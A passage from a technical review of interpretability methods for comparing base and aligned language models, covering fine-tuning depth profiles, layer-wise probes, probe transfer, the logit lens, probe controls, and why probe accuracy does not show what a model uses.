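Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested this explanation with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but he included a recurrent network and a state-space model, which carry information along a text in a running state instead of using attention. He compared each fine-tuned model with its original on 290 inputs at seven depths, from a tenth of the way up the model to the last layer. His measures were 1 − CKA and a Procrustes distance rescaled to run from 0 to $\sqrt{2}$, so growth in the length of the stream can't inflate either. He then fitted a straight line to the seven distances, where a positive slope means that the gap tends to widen towards the output.

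Of 190 runs with ordinary training on the nine smaller models, 189 had a positive slope, and the exception was nearly flat (−0.03). The six larger models also had positive slopes. Billa's standard condition lowered the learning rate by 5% with each layer down from the top, which by itself favours a late peak, but the slopes were also positive when every layer had the same learning rate.

The distance can peak before the last layer even when the slope is positive. When Billa trained Pythia-160m with SimCSE, a method that teaches a model to give similar vectors to two versions of the same sentence, the slope was 0.418, but the distance was 1.18 at 40% depth and only 0.571 at the last layer. The slope was positive mainly because the distance at the shallowest depth was so small. In several other runs with Pythia and CodeGen, the distance also rises and then falls.

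In another set of runs, Billa froze the lower half of the network, which shows how unchanged layers affect the difference between the models. BERT-base still differed from its original inside the frozen half, presumably because the token embeddings below it had changed. The distance grew by about half across the frozen layers, from 0.058 at 10% depth to 0.090 at 40%, even though the measure corrects for length. In Pythia-160m, the distance shrank over the same range, from 0.092 to 0.071. Unchanged layers can therefore increase or reduce the difference, depending on the model.

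To test the gradient explanation, Billa added what he calls the equal-step control. After every training step, he rescaled each layer's update so that

$$\frac{\|\Delta W_\ell\|}{\|W_\ell\|} = 0.001$$

where $W_\ell$ stands for the weights of the layer and $\Delta W_\ell$ for the change to them. Each update keeps its direction, but every layer now moves by the same fraction of its own size. If larger updates near the output were the whole explanation, the slope should disappear.

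He applied the control to five transformers, some with sequential blocks and others with parallel blocks. A sequential block follows the update rule given earlier, in which attention acts first. In a parallel block, attention and the MLP take the same stream as input, and the layer adds their outputs. The table gives the Procrustes slopes for two of the training objectives. "Own objective" means that the model continued its pretraining task on Wikipedia text.

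| Model | Block type | Own objective, standard | Own objective, equal-step | SimCSE, standard | SimCSE, equal-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |

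Across all four objectives, the slope persisted in 10 of 12 cases for the sequential models and in 2 of 8 for the parallel ones. Billa counts a slope of 0.018 in Pythia as a collapse. Update size therefore can't explain every late peak, since OPT's slope became steeper without the advantage in update size, but it may explain most of Pythia's slope.

The difference between the two designs reversed in larger models, although Billa describes it as narrowing. He repeated the control with each model's own objective, and it lowered the slope from 0.219 to 0.099 on OPT-1.3B and raised it from 0.174 to 0.265 on Pythia-1.4B. OPT's equal-step slope was 0.296 above Pythia's among the small models but 0.166 below it among the larger ones. With one run per model, it is hard to tell whether size, block type or something else about these two families is responsible.

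The negative slopes also need some caution. Under SimCSE, the lower layers of these text-generating models normally receive almost no gradient. The control enlarges their tiny updates to the same relative size as the other layers' updates, and Billa thinks this mostly amplifies noise. A collapsed slope may therefore be a product of the control and be weak evidence about the model. He also chose the ratio of 0.001 to make the total change comparable to that of standard training, but in his detailed results many equal-step runs moved much further. At 40% depth, Pythia's distance under its own objective was 0.088 with standard training and 0.956 with equal steps. Pythia's equal-step profile also rises to a peak in the middle and falls again, although the straight line fitted through it has a slope of zero.

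The main limitation for alignment is that Billa tested no instruction tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning from feedback. Most of his models also had at most 350 million parameters. In eight of nine models, the slope tended to be steeper when an objective's gradient at the last layer differed more from that of the pretraining objective. Supervised fine-tuning still trains a model to predict the next token, so it may behave more like the further-pretraining runs than like SimCSE. Preference training has a different objective, so its behavior is harder to predict from these results.

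### What a profile needs before anyone can read it

Comparing layers requires normalising the distance between the base and aligned models' activations, because the raw distance grows as the residual stream grows. Dividing by the norm of the base model's activations is enough, as is using a measure that ignores overall scale. If the raw distance rises in the last layers but the normalised distance doesn't, the rise isn't evidence of where training acted.

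A profile should also be compared with that of a control fine-tune, which is the same base model trained for as long and with the same optimiser, but on data unrelated to the behaviour in question. Billa's runs with each model's own objective come close to this, because they only trained the models on more ordinary text. CKA at the last layer still fell to 0.93 in Pythia-160m, 0.92 in OPT-125m and 0.40 in GPT-2 medium. Zhao and colleagues' largest model had a CKA of about 0.94 at its last layer after supervised fine-tuning. The models and inputs are too different for a direct comparison, but a late drop of that size can occur without any training as an assistant.

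The change also peaks in much the same place whatever the task. Li and colleagues measured changes in the geometry of the activations as well as in attention patterns. In all their models and tasks, the largest changes came in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Because sentiment classification, question answering and translation share this peak, it can't show where in the model any one of them is located.

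In a study of robot control, the difference at the last layer came mostly from the form of the output. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared two versions of a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Both had learned the same tasks, but one produced movements as discrete tokens and the other as continuous numbers. At the last layer, the cosine similarity between their average activations was 0.917 to 0.938. Versions that had learned different tasks but shared the continuous output were much more similar, at 0.973 to 0.992. Without this second comparison, the late difference might have been mistaken for task knowledge.

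Aligned models use a chat template and have a characteristic way of opening a reply. A control trained on plain web text would not separate the effects of this format from those of refusal. A better control for refusal would be trained on ordinary conversations in the same template, with no dangerous requests or refusals. Merchant and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models differed much more from the original on text like the training data than on Wikipedia sentences, so researchers should run both the aligned model and the control on prompts where the behaviour occurs.

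Repeating the same fine-tune with different random seeds can help test whether the pattern is due to chance, but it can't rule out inherited gaps or a change in output format, which would recur with every seed. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) found the largest CKA change at the third-to-last layer of its model. The profile was almost identical across three seeds (a correlation of 0.99) and when the prompts were paraphrased, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the paper describes the result as correlational.

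Finally, researchers have to break the gap down by layer. The increment $\Delta_\ell - \Delta_{\ell-1}$ removes what a layer inherited, but, as the four-layer example showed, it still mixes the effect of changed weights with the response of unchanged weights to different inputs. Nuti and colleagues' method separates the two using about as much compute as running both models once. Researchers can then divide each layer's fine-tuning component by the length of the stream at that point and plot the result against depth. The method feeds both sets of weights the aligned model's activations, and using the base model's instead could give a different split. If the two versions peak at different layers, the contribution of the changed weights depends on changes in earlier layers and can't be attributed to any single layer.

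## Training a probe at every layer of both models

A probe, unlike a divergence profile, targets a single property, such as whether a statement is true. The researcher trains a separate probe at each layer and tests it on new inputs to see which layers the property can be decoded from. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed the method in 2016 for understanding a network's intermediate layers. The network's weights stay fixed, so a linear probe can succeed only if the layer already represents the property in an easily readable form.

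### From labelled texts to a curve

The first step is to collect inputs with labels. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B, an aligned model, 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model answered 58 of them and asked a clarifying question about the other 42. The probe had to predict whether the model would answer or ask a question before the model produced its first word.

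The researcher must then choose a token position. Jalal-Kamali used the last token of the prompt, where the activation can draw on the whole request. Laubrock also trained probes on the tokens of the text the model was judging, because a property can be easier to decode there than at the last token.

The next step is to standardise each dimension of the activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training inputs only. Without standardisation, a few dimensions with very large values could dominate the probe. It also makes layers easier to compare, since the values in the residual stream grow with depth.

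The usual classifier is logistic regression. It turns a standardised activation $z$ into a probability that the label $y$ is 1:

$$P(y = 1 \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

Training looks for the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid z_i) + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

The second term penalises large weights. Jalal-Kamali had only 100 activations, each with 8,192 dimensions, so without this penalty the probe could have fitted any labels perfectly, even random ones.

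A simpler option is to use the difference between the two classes' average activations as $w$. This requires no optimisation or tuning, and with little data it can give a steadier direction. Jalal-Kamali split the 100 requests in half and computed a direction from each half using both class means and penalised regression. Both methods separated the requests in the other half about equally well, with AUCs between 0.89 and 0.96. But the two class-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, while the two regression directions had a similarity of only 0.29. Probes with nearly the same accuracy can therefore point in quite different directions, which matters if the direction will be reused for steering.

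A probe must be tested on inputs it was not trained on. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the inputs into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test set. The researcher must choose the penalty strength $\lambda$ by a separate cross-validation within the training parts, so that the test data don't influence the probe. Related inputs, such as paraphrases of one dangerous request, must also stay on the same side of the split. Laubrock's data pair each human text with AI-written texts on the same subject, and he keeps each group together so that a probe can't succeed by recognising the topic. Du and colleagues used a stricter test, training on five datasets of true and false statements and testing on a sixth with a different subject.

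The score itself is usually the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen input from one class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen input from the other:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(w \cdot z^{+} > w \cdot z^{-})$$

Plain accuracy can mislead when the classes differ in size. One of Laubrock's collections has 239 AI texts and 61 human ones, so a classifier that always answered "AI" would be right 80% of the time with an AUC of 0.5. Jalal-Kamali dealt with the same problem by using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two classes. Repeating the whole procedure at every layer gives a curve of scores by layer. A base model and its aligned version can be compared by drawing a curve for each with the same texts, labels and folds.

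### The same property in both models

The most direct way to compare the two models is to train separate probes on each and compare their accuracy layer by layer. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this for base and aligned models from five families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes had to tell apart malicious questions, taken from three public collections, and harmless ones written by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. At the last token, accuracy was close to 80% after the first layer and above 95% a few layers later, and it was about the same for base and aligned models. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining, not during alignment.

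That conclusion may be right, but the 95% figure is weak evidence about ethical concepts because the two classes also came from different sources. In an experiment reported in the paper's appendix, Zhou and colleagues took only the harmless questions and trained probes to tell those written by GPT-4 from those written by Claude. The topics were very similar, yet accuracy averaged 94% to 97% across layers. Claude's questions were somewhat longer (13.9 tokens on average, against 9.8), but they couldn't establish whether length was the reason. If a probe can tell two AI authors apart this well, it can presumably also tell a chatbot's questions from those in a collection of attacks, whatever the topics.

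When probes on both models are close to 100% accurate, alignment training could have made the property much more prominent without changing the accuracy curve.

*Aligned Probing* avoids the ceiling by training probes to predict a graded property, the toxicity score that Perspective API, a widely used automatic scorer, gives a text. It used 22,000 prompts and measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual scores. In six base models, the correlation for prompt toxicity peaked at 0.83 in the first third of the layers and then declined. Instruction tuning raised this correlation and lowered the correlations for the toxicity of the model's output. Both changes were mainly in the upper layers.

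The result for prompts is easier to interpret than the one for outputs, because both models received the same prompts with the same labels, while the labels for their outputs differed. On toxic prompts, the most toxic of 25 continuations had an average toxicity of 0.62 in the base models and 0.33 in the instruction-tuned ones. If the tuned models' outputs also varied less in toxicity, that alone would lower the correlation, even if the activations held just as much information.

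*Aligned Probing* also examined models that DPO had made less toxic. Their upper layers held less information about toxicity, but also less about unrelated properties such as input length. A lower probe curve after alignment may therefore have nothing to do with the behaviour being studied, and checking this requires probing for an unrelated property as well.

### Testing one model's probe on the other

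Two separately trained probes could reach the same accuracy by using different directions. Probe transfer tests for this by training a probe on one model's activations and applying it, unchanged, to the other's.

Du and colleagues tested truthfulness probes on Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained four worked examples and then a statement to judge. Each probe was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements at the last token. The table compares a probe from the aligned model with one from the base model, both tested on the aligned model's activations.

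| Subject of the test statements | Aligned model's own probe | Base model's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Miscellaneous facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's probe did better on three subjects and worse on three, by at most 2.3 points, so a single direction works in both models. Du and colleagues tested only one layer, which they chose by activation patching, so the result doesn't show whether the probe would transfer equally well at other layers.

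Failed transfers need more care, because a probe can fail for a trivial reason. Suppose alignment training adds the same vector $c$ to every activation. The probe's score then becomes

$$w \cdot (h + c) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot c$$

Every score moves by the same amount, $w \cdot c$. The inputs keep their order, so the AUC doesn't change. But if the shift pushes every score past the threshold, the probe classifies every input the same way and its accuracy drops to chance. Researchers should therefore report AUC for transferred probes, or subtract each model's average activation first.

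For refusal, Du and colleagues tested transfer by steering instead of classification. They computed each model's refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, added it while the model answered harmless requests, and counted how many replies opened with a refusal. They tested the base model, Meta's aligned version, and a version of the base model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, on the Tülu 3 data.

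| Model steered | No steering | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Fully aligned | 0% | 100% | 8% |

The base model's direction barely affected the fully aligned model but worked quite well on the fine-tuned one. When Du and colleagues removed the direction during harmful requests, refusal rates in the two models stayed at 95% and 99%. They cite an earlier study by Kissane and colleagues for the successful transfer from aligned to base models.

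Different developers trained the two models on different data, so the gap between 85% and 8% doesn't show that later stages of post-training replaced the direction. Although adding the base model's direction to the aligned model's activations doesn't cause refusals, a probe using that direction might still separate harmful from harmless requests there.

### Asking which model an activation came from

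In a third design, the researcher trains a classifier to tell whether an activation came from the base model or the aligned model. This classifier will often score close to 100% for uninformative reasons, so high accuracy at a layer is not a reliable sign that alignment made a difference there.

Suppose again that alignment training adds one constant vector to every activation, and that it is tiny, only a tenth of a standard deviation in each dimension. Someone looking at a single dimension could identify the model correctly just 52% of the time. But a linear classifier adds up the evidence from all dimensions. If there are 4,096 of them and they vary independently, the distance between the two models along the best direction is

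$$0.1 \times \sqrt{4096} = 6.4$$

standard deviations, which is enough for an accuracy of 99.9%. Real dimensions are correlated, so the exact figure would differ, but the classifier needs only one direction in which the offset is large compared with the ordinary variation between texts.

The mean shift that Zhao and colleagues measured, small in most layers and large in the last few, is an offset of this kind. When a probe's accuracy is already near 100%, it doesn't show whether the shift is small or large, because it has almost no room to rise. Accuracy also doesn't show what the offset does, which might be to make the model more likely to refuse or more likely to use bullet points. Because the residual stream carries earlier additions forward, an offset that arises at layer 3 can keep accuracy near 100% at every later layer.

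Subtracting each model's average activation removes the offset, but it also removes nearly everything a linear classifier could use. It is more useful to test whether the difference between the models depends on the input. The researcher can compute $a_i - b_i$, the aligned model's activation minus the base model's on the same text, and train a probe to predict from this difference whether the request was harmful. A constant offset cannot help the probe because it is the same for harmful and harmless requests.

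### Reading a layer without training a probe

A language model already has a built-in classifier. Its output head takes the final activation, rescales it and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this head to earlier layers:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

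The result shows which token the model would produce if it stopped at layer $\ell$. The method needs no labels or training, and one can run it on both the base and aligned models.

Zhao and colleagues predicted the next token directly from the output of each layer. In OLMo 2 32B, accuracy stayed below 0.05 for the first 50 layers. It rose to more than 0.60 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, over the last 14 layers, then fell to 0.52 at the final layer. They describe the pattern as dormancy followed by emergence and connect it with the changes they had found in late layers after fine-tuning.

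Layer 30 may still hold information about the answer even if its value is near zero. Training fits the output head to the last layer's activations, and earlier layers may hold the same information along other directions. Suppose the final layer represents "Paris" as (1, 0) and "Rome" as (−1, 0), and the head reads the first coordinate. If an earlier layer represents them as (0, 1) and (0, −1), the head gives both a score of zero, while a trained probe would separate them perfectly. Accuracy also counts only the top-ranked token, so the right answer could rise from thousandth place to second without affecting the curve. A layer might also encode which country the question is about before later layers turn this into a word.

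We should expect a late rise in any model that produces its output at the end. We would have to compare the curves of the base and fine-tuned models to find where fine-tuning acted, and even that comparison could mislead, because the lens might fit one model's middle layers better than the other's.

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, found a case where this kind of mismatch seriously distorts a comparison. The test material was 278 pairs of short texts that differ only in a detail that reverses the answer, such as a negation. For each text $x$, the lens gives the margin between the two candidate answers at every layer, and subtracting one text's margin from the other's cancels any general preference for one of the words:

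$$\mathrm{margin}_x(\ell) = \mathrm{logit}_\ell(t_{\text{pos}}) - \mathrm{logit}_\ell(t_{\text{neg}})$$

$$D(\ell) = \mathrm{margin}_a(\ell) - \mathrm{margin}_b(\ell)$$

In the middle layers, $D$ often had the opposite sign from its value at the output, as if the models first favoured the wrong answer and corrected it later. Deng calls this a "wrong-dip" and checked it by moving middle-layer activations into a neutral prompt and seeing which answer the model then preferred. For Llama, the dip was 0.72 when measured with the lens and 0.023 when measured with this check.

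A difference in scale between the two measures could explain part of that gap, but not why they rank models differently. On one set of test items, base Llama 3 8B had a deeper dip than base Qwen2.5 1.5B when measured with the lens (0.72 against 0.49), but a shallower one when measured with the check (0.05 against 0.13).

Deng therefore relied on the check to compare base and aligned models. Alignment deepened the dip by 0.14 to 0.18 in the Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion or more parameters, and made it slightly shallower in Llama 3 8B. All the models answered at least 97% of the pairs correctly, so these changes were not visible in their outputs. Deng, an independent researcher working alone, ran most of the conditions only once, so the result needs replication.

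The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to fix the mismatch by learning a small translation for each layer before applying the output head, but this brings back the problems of a trained probe. The dip shrank when Deng trained a tuned lens on texts like the test pairs, and came back when the training texts were general. According to Deng, the first lens had learned to correct the effect it was supposed to measure.

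### Controls

The simplest check on a probe is to shuffle the labels. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels among the inputs and repeats the entire procedure to see how well the probe scores when labels and inputs are unrelated. Jalal-Kamali did this 200 times at each layer. From layer 16 on, the score with the real labels was higher than every shuffled score, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005. A researcher making a claim about the peak score across layers should compare it with the peak from each shuffle, because the best of many layers will look good by chance.

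A probe score well above chance on randomly assigned labels suggests a fault in the procedure. Zhou and colleagues shuffled their harmless questions and labelled half of them 0 and half 1. Accuracy was close to 50% in most cases, but it averaged 66% to 67% in the Mistral models and Llama 3 when the prompts used the chat template. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the attention design of these models might be responsible. But if the labels are random and the classes are equal, no attention design should help a probe classify unseen inputs. The cause is more likely something in the evaluation, such as unequal classes in those runs.

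John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test whether a probe is powerful enough to memorise, which shuffling whole inputs doesn't reveal. In a control task about individual words, each word receives a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be 1 and "run" always 0. A probe that memorises these labels in training will score well in the test, because the same words come up again. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Aligned Probing* used selectivity to validate its toxicity curves. For properties of a whole prompt, a similar control gives every topic or template a random label and uses the same topics or templates in training and test.

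Neither control would have caught the problem with Zhou and colleagues' sources, because the difference between the sources was real. Catching it requires knowing how well the property can be predicted without the model. Laubrock's classifiers, trained on counts of words and short word sequences, also separated human from AI texts well. A probe could therefore succeed on those texts using surface statistics alone. The same concern applies to toxicity. In *Aligned Probing*, the models encoded kinds of toxicity that depend on single words, such as profanity, more strongly than threats, which depend on context.

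Another baseline is a probe trained on the input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Zhou and colleagues got near-chance accuracy this way, which they took as evidence that their probes were not overfitting. But they used only the last token's embedding. With a chat template, the last token is the same in every prompt, so its embedding can't distinguish one prompt from another. A fair baseline averages the embeddings of all the tokens in the text, which gives the probe roughly the same information as word counts.

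Finally, the researcher can probe a model that did not produce the behaviour. Jalal-Kamali gave the same requests to Llama 3.2 1B and trained a probe on its activations to predict whether the 70B model would ask a clarifying question. This probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, against 0.866 for the 70B model's own probe. The 1B model's probe thus beat chance by 22 points, presumably because some requests are more ambiguous than others. The 70B model's probe beat chance by 37 points. The extra 14 or 15 points might reflect the 70B model's own tendency to ask, or they might only show that a larger model represents the same ambiguity in more detail, as Jalal-Kamali acknowledges.

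The base version of the 70B model would be a better control. It is the same size and was pretrained on the same text, so a gap between its probe and the aligned model's would be easier to attribute to alignment. If there were no gap, the probe would be predicting the aligned model's behaviour from features that were present before alignment training.

### The top of a flat curve

Probe curves often rise and then level off. Jalal-Kamali's curve started at 0.63, reached 0.74 at layer 20 and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. It is easy to mistake the highest-scoring layer on such a plateau for the only layer where the model represents the property.

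The size of the test set shows why this is risky. For a balanced accuracy of $p$ with $n_1$ and $n_2$ inputs in the two classes, the standard error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

With $p = 0.85$ and classes of 42 and 58, this is 0.036, nearly the width of the whole plateau. Three or four requests crossing the threshold are enough to move a layer from the bottom of the plateau to the top.

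Jalal-Kamali measured every fourth layer, so the plateau contains 11 measured layers. If all 11 were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the true accuracy by about 1.6 standard errors on average, or nearly 6 points. The scores vary less than this because the errors are correlated: all the layers classify the same requests, and neighbouring layers have similar activations. Even so, a peak of 0.866 could occur if true accuracy were the same across the plateau.

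The noise can also differ between layers. *Aligned Probing* trained 20 probes per layer, with different folds and random seeds. Layers 1 and 23 had similar average scores, but the standard deviation was 0.006 at layer 1 and 0.038 at layer 23. A researcher who trained only one probe per layer would be much more likely to find an unusually high score at layer 23 than at layer 1.

One can test how strongly the data support a single best layer by resampling the source groups with replacement many times, recomputing the whole curve and recording the best layer each time. If the best layer varies between 36 and 76, the finding is that range rather than a single layer.

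This matters even more when comparing two models. Suppose the base and aligned models both have a flat stretch of 11 measured layers, with independent noise. Their peaks would fall on the same layer only one time in 11, and in the other ten, alignment training would seem to have moved the property to a different depth. Jalal-Kamali chose layer 40 for steering without relying on the peak, because that layer lies on the plateau and leaves half of the network for the intervention to act on.

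## Why an accurate probe does not show what the model uses

Once a researcher has trained a probe at every layer, it is tempting to go straight from its accuracy to a plan for intervening. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The probe is most accurate at layer 20.
2. So the model represents the property at layer 20.
3. So the model uses the property at layer 20.
4. So layer 20 is the place to intervene.

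Each conclusion can be false even when the line above it is true. The first line is often doubtful too, because many probe curves have a flat top. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small models to track how deeply brackets are nested, and the probes reached 100% accuracy at two to four consecutive layers. In one four-layer model, the "best" layer was the third in some training runs and the fourth in others. Deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's task performance by 12% to 14% at the third layer and had no effect on it at the fourth, so the result depended on which of the tied layers was chosen.

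### A good probe and a useless direction

Suppose the activations at layer 20 have only two dimensions. On axis 1, harmful requests average +1 and harmless ones −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold at 0 is two standard deviations from each average, so a probe that uses it classifies 97.7% of requests correctly.

Suppose the later layers compute a score $s$ from axis 2 alone, and $s$ determines whether the model refuses. Moving an activation along axis 1 by any amount does not change $s$. The probe's accuracy is unaffected, because neither its training nor its test involved $s$.

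The later layers might also read axis 1 with the opposite sign:

$$s = -0.5\,x_1 + 3\,x_2$$

Suppose the average harmful request is at (1, 0.3) and the average harmless one is at (−1, −0.3). Their scores are +0.4 and −0.4, so the model leans towards refusing the harmful requests. A researcher who wants more refusals moves the average harmless request 2 units up axis 1, to the harmful average on that axis. The score changes by −0.5 × 2 = −1, from −0.4 to −1.4, which makes the model less likely to refuse.

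The full difference between the two averages is (2, 0.6), and adding it would change $s$ by +0.8, which is the intended direction. A trained probe weights each axis by how cleanly that axis separates the classes, so if axis 2 is noisy, the probe gives it almost no weight, however strongly the later layers depend on it. The difference of averages is therefore the safer steering vector here, but it is guaranteed to work only because $s$ is a linear function of the activation, and the later layers of a real model are not linear.

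### What the probe may be reading instead

A probe may get its accuracy from a feature that merely accompanies the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use such a feature even when doing so does not improve its accuracy.

Suppose axis 1 now measures harmfulness and axis 2 measures length. Two harmful requests are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two harmless ones are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only harmfulness classifies all four correctly, and the nearest points are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights both axes equally also classifies all four correctly, but every point is 1.41 from its boundary. Training a classifier to maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest points, produces the second probe. Logistic regression without a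 penalty moves towards the same solution if it trains for long enough. The resulting probe uses length even though harmfulness alone is enough for perfect accuracy. According to the proof, a probe will also use an accompanying feature if that feature separates the cases nearest the boundary.

The probe can also compute the property itself. Jiang points out that the nesting depth of brackets equals the number opened minus the number closed. A model might represent both counts without ever subtracting one from the other, and a linear probe with weights of +1 and −1 would still recover the depth perfectly. Nonlinear probes can compute far more. Control tasks, which detect memorisation by the probe, would not detect this subtraction.

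### Decodable information that makes no difference

Even if the model represents the property, it may not use it. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces this problem to how the model and the probe are trained. The model learns its task first, and the probe then learns from the model's activations without reference to that task.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can detect a property that could not have helped the model with its training task. They trained small pre-transformer sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In a control version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose an answer. They then trained probes to distinguish past from present tense in other sentences. For one type of model, the probe was 82.8% accurate after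 the control training and 82.9% accurate after training on mixed tenses, where chance was 50%.

Much of this came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When the models learned their embeddings from scratch, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and nearly equal. In another experiment, with artificial strings, the researchers inserted a letter at random into half the inputs. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Models with fewer dimensions retained less information about it.

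A property that a probe can decode from an aligned model may be left over from pretraining and play no part in the behaviour that alignment training added.

The residual stream can also retain information that the model no longer uses. Suppose the first 12 layers detect that a request is harmful, layer 13 reads this and writes a signal to refuse, and no later layer reads the original information. Unless something erases that information, a probe will still find it at layer 30. The probe may be more accurate there than at layer 12 because it can also use the refusal signal. But changing the harmfulness information at layer 30 would be too late to affect the decision to refuse.

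### Erasing the property and watching the model

A more direct test is to remove the property from the activations and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe, projected the activations to remove the directions it used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection.

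They first applied it to BERT's final activations and measured how well the model could still predict words. Before any erasure, it was right 94% of the time, a high score because BERT can see the word it has to predict in this setting. Since removing anything can do damage, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property of the word | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions |
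|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes found phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after this information was erased. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was not correlated with how much erasing a property hurt word prediction. But six properties are few, and the amount erased varied greatly between them. Erasing syntactic roles removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much harm. Elazar and colleagues therefore don't rank the properties by importance.

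They also erased properties from one layer at a time. When the word was hidden, as it is during BERT's training, erasing the 12 parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could decode them accurately only towards the last layers. When the word was visible, erasing them did the most damage at layer 11, even though the probes were over 80% accurate at every layer. Erasing phrase boundaries with the word hidden did the most damage at layers 5 to 7, which fits the suggestion that BERT no longer uses them by the top of the network.

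If erasing a property from an early layer reduces performance only slightly, the model may still use the property there, because later layers can rebuild it. When the word was visible, erasing part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. Erasing it from a layer after the seventh lowered their accuracy by 17 to 46 points.

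Kumar and colleagues showed that erasure also inherits the faults of the probes that guide it. In the example with four requests, the trained probe weighted harmfulness and length equally. Deleting its direction moves both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0), and moves the other two points to (2, −2) and (−2, 2). A model that used only length loses that information for two of the four requests. Its performance drops, and a researcher using amnesic probing would attribute the drop to harmfulness, which the model never used. In experiments on real and artificial text, erasure destroyed more of the task's own features the more strongly the property was correlated with the task, and eventually the model could only guess.

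Elazar and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. After each erasure, they gave the model the correct value of the erased property as an extra input and retrained its last stage. Word prediction recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for syntactic roles, so erasing syntactic roles had removed other information too. Full recovery doesn't rule this out, because the retrained model may have learned to compensate. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changes the encoded information instead of only removing it.

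### Why deleting one direction is not enough

Many researchers use a quicker version of this test. They delete only the probe's own direction $\hat{w}$,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

and take a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needed the property, and no drop as evidence that it did not. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the property. Jiang checked this by training a fresh probe on the altered activations.

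The models had four layers of 128 dimensions and covered five architectures, including transformers and Mamba, a recurrent alternative. Each learned one of three tasks: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity), which arrangement of three objects results from a series of moves (permutations), or how deeply brackets are nested. Four training runs for each combination of architecture and task gave 60 models. In 58 of them, the fresh probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's, so a probe could still find nearly all of the deleted information elsewhere.

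Deleting the coordinate a probe reads and measuring the model's performance does not show whether the model needs the property. Suppose an activation holds the property twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second. If the model's later layers read the first coordinate, performance collapses even though the information is still available. If they read the second, performance is unchanged even though the model depends entirely on the property.

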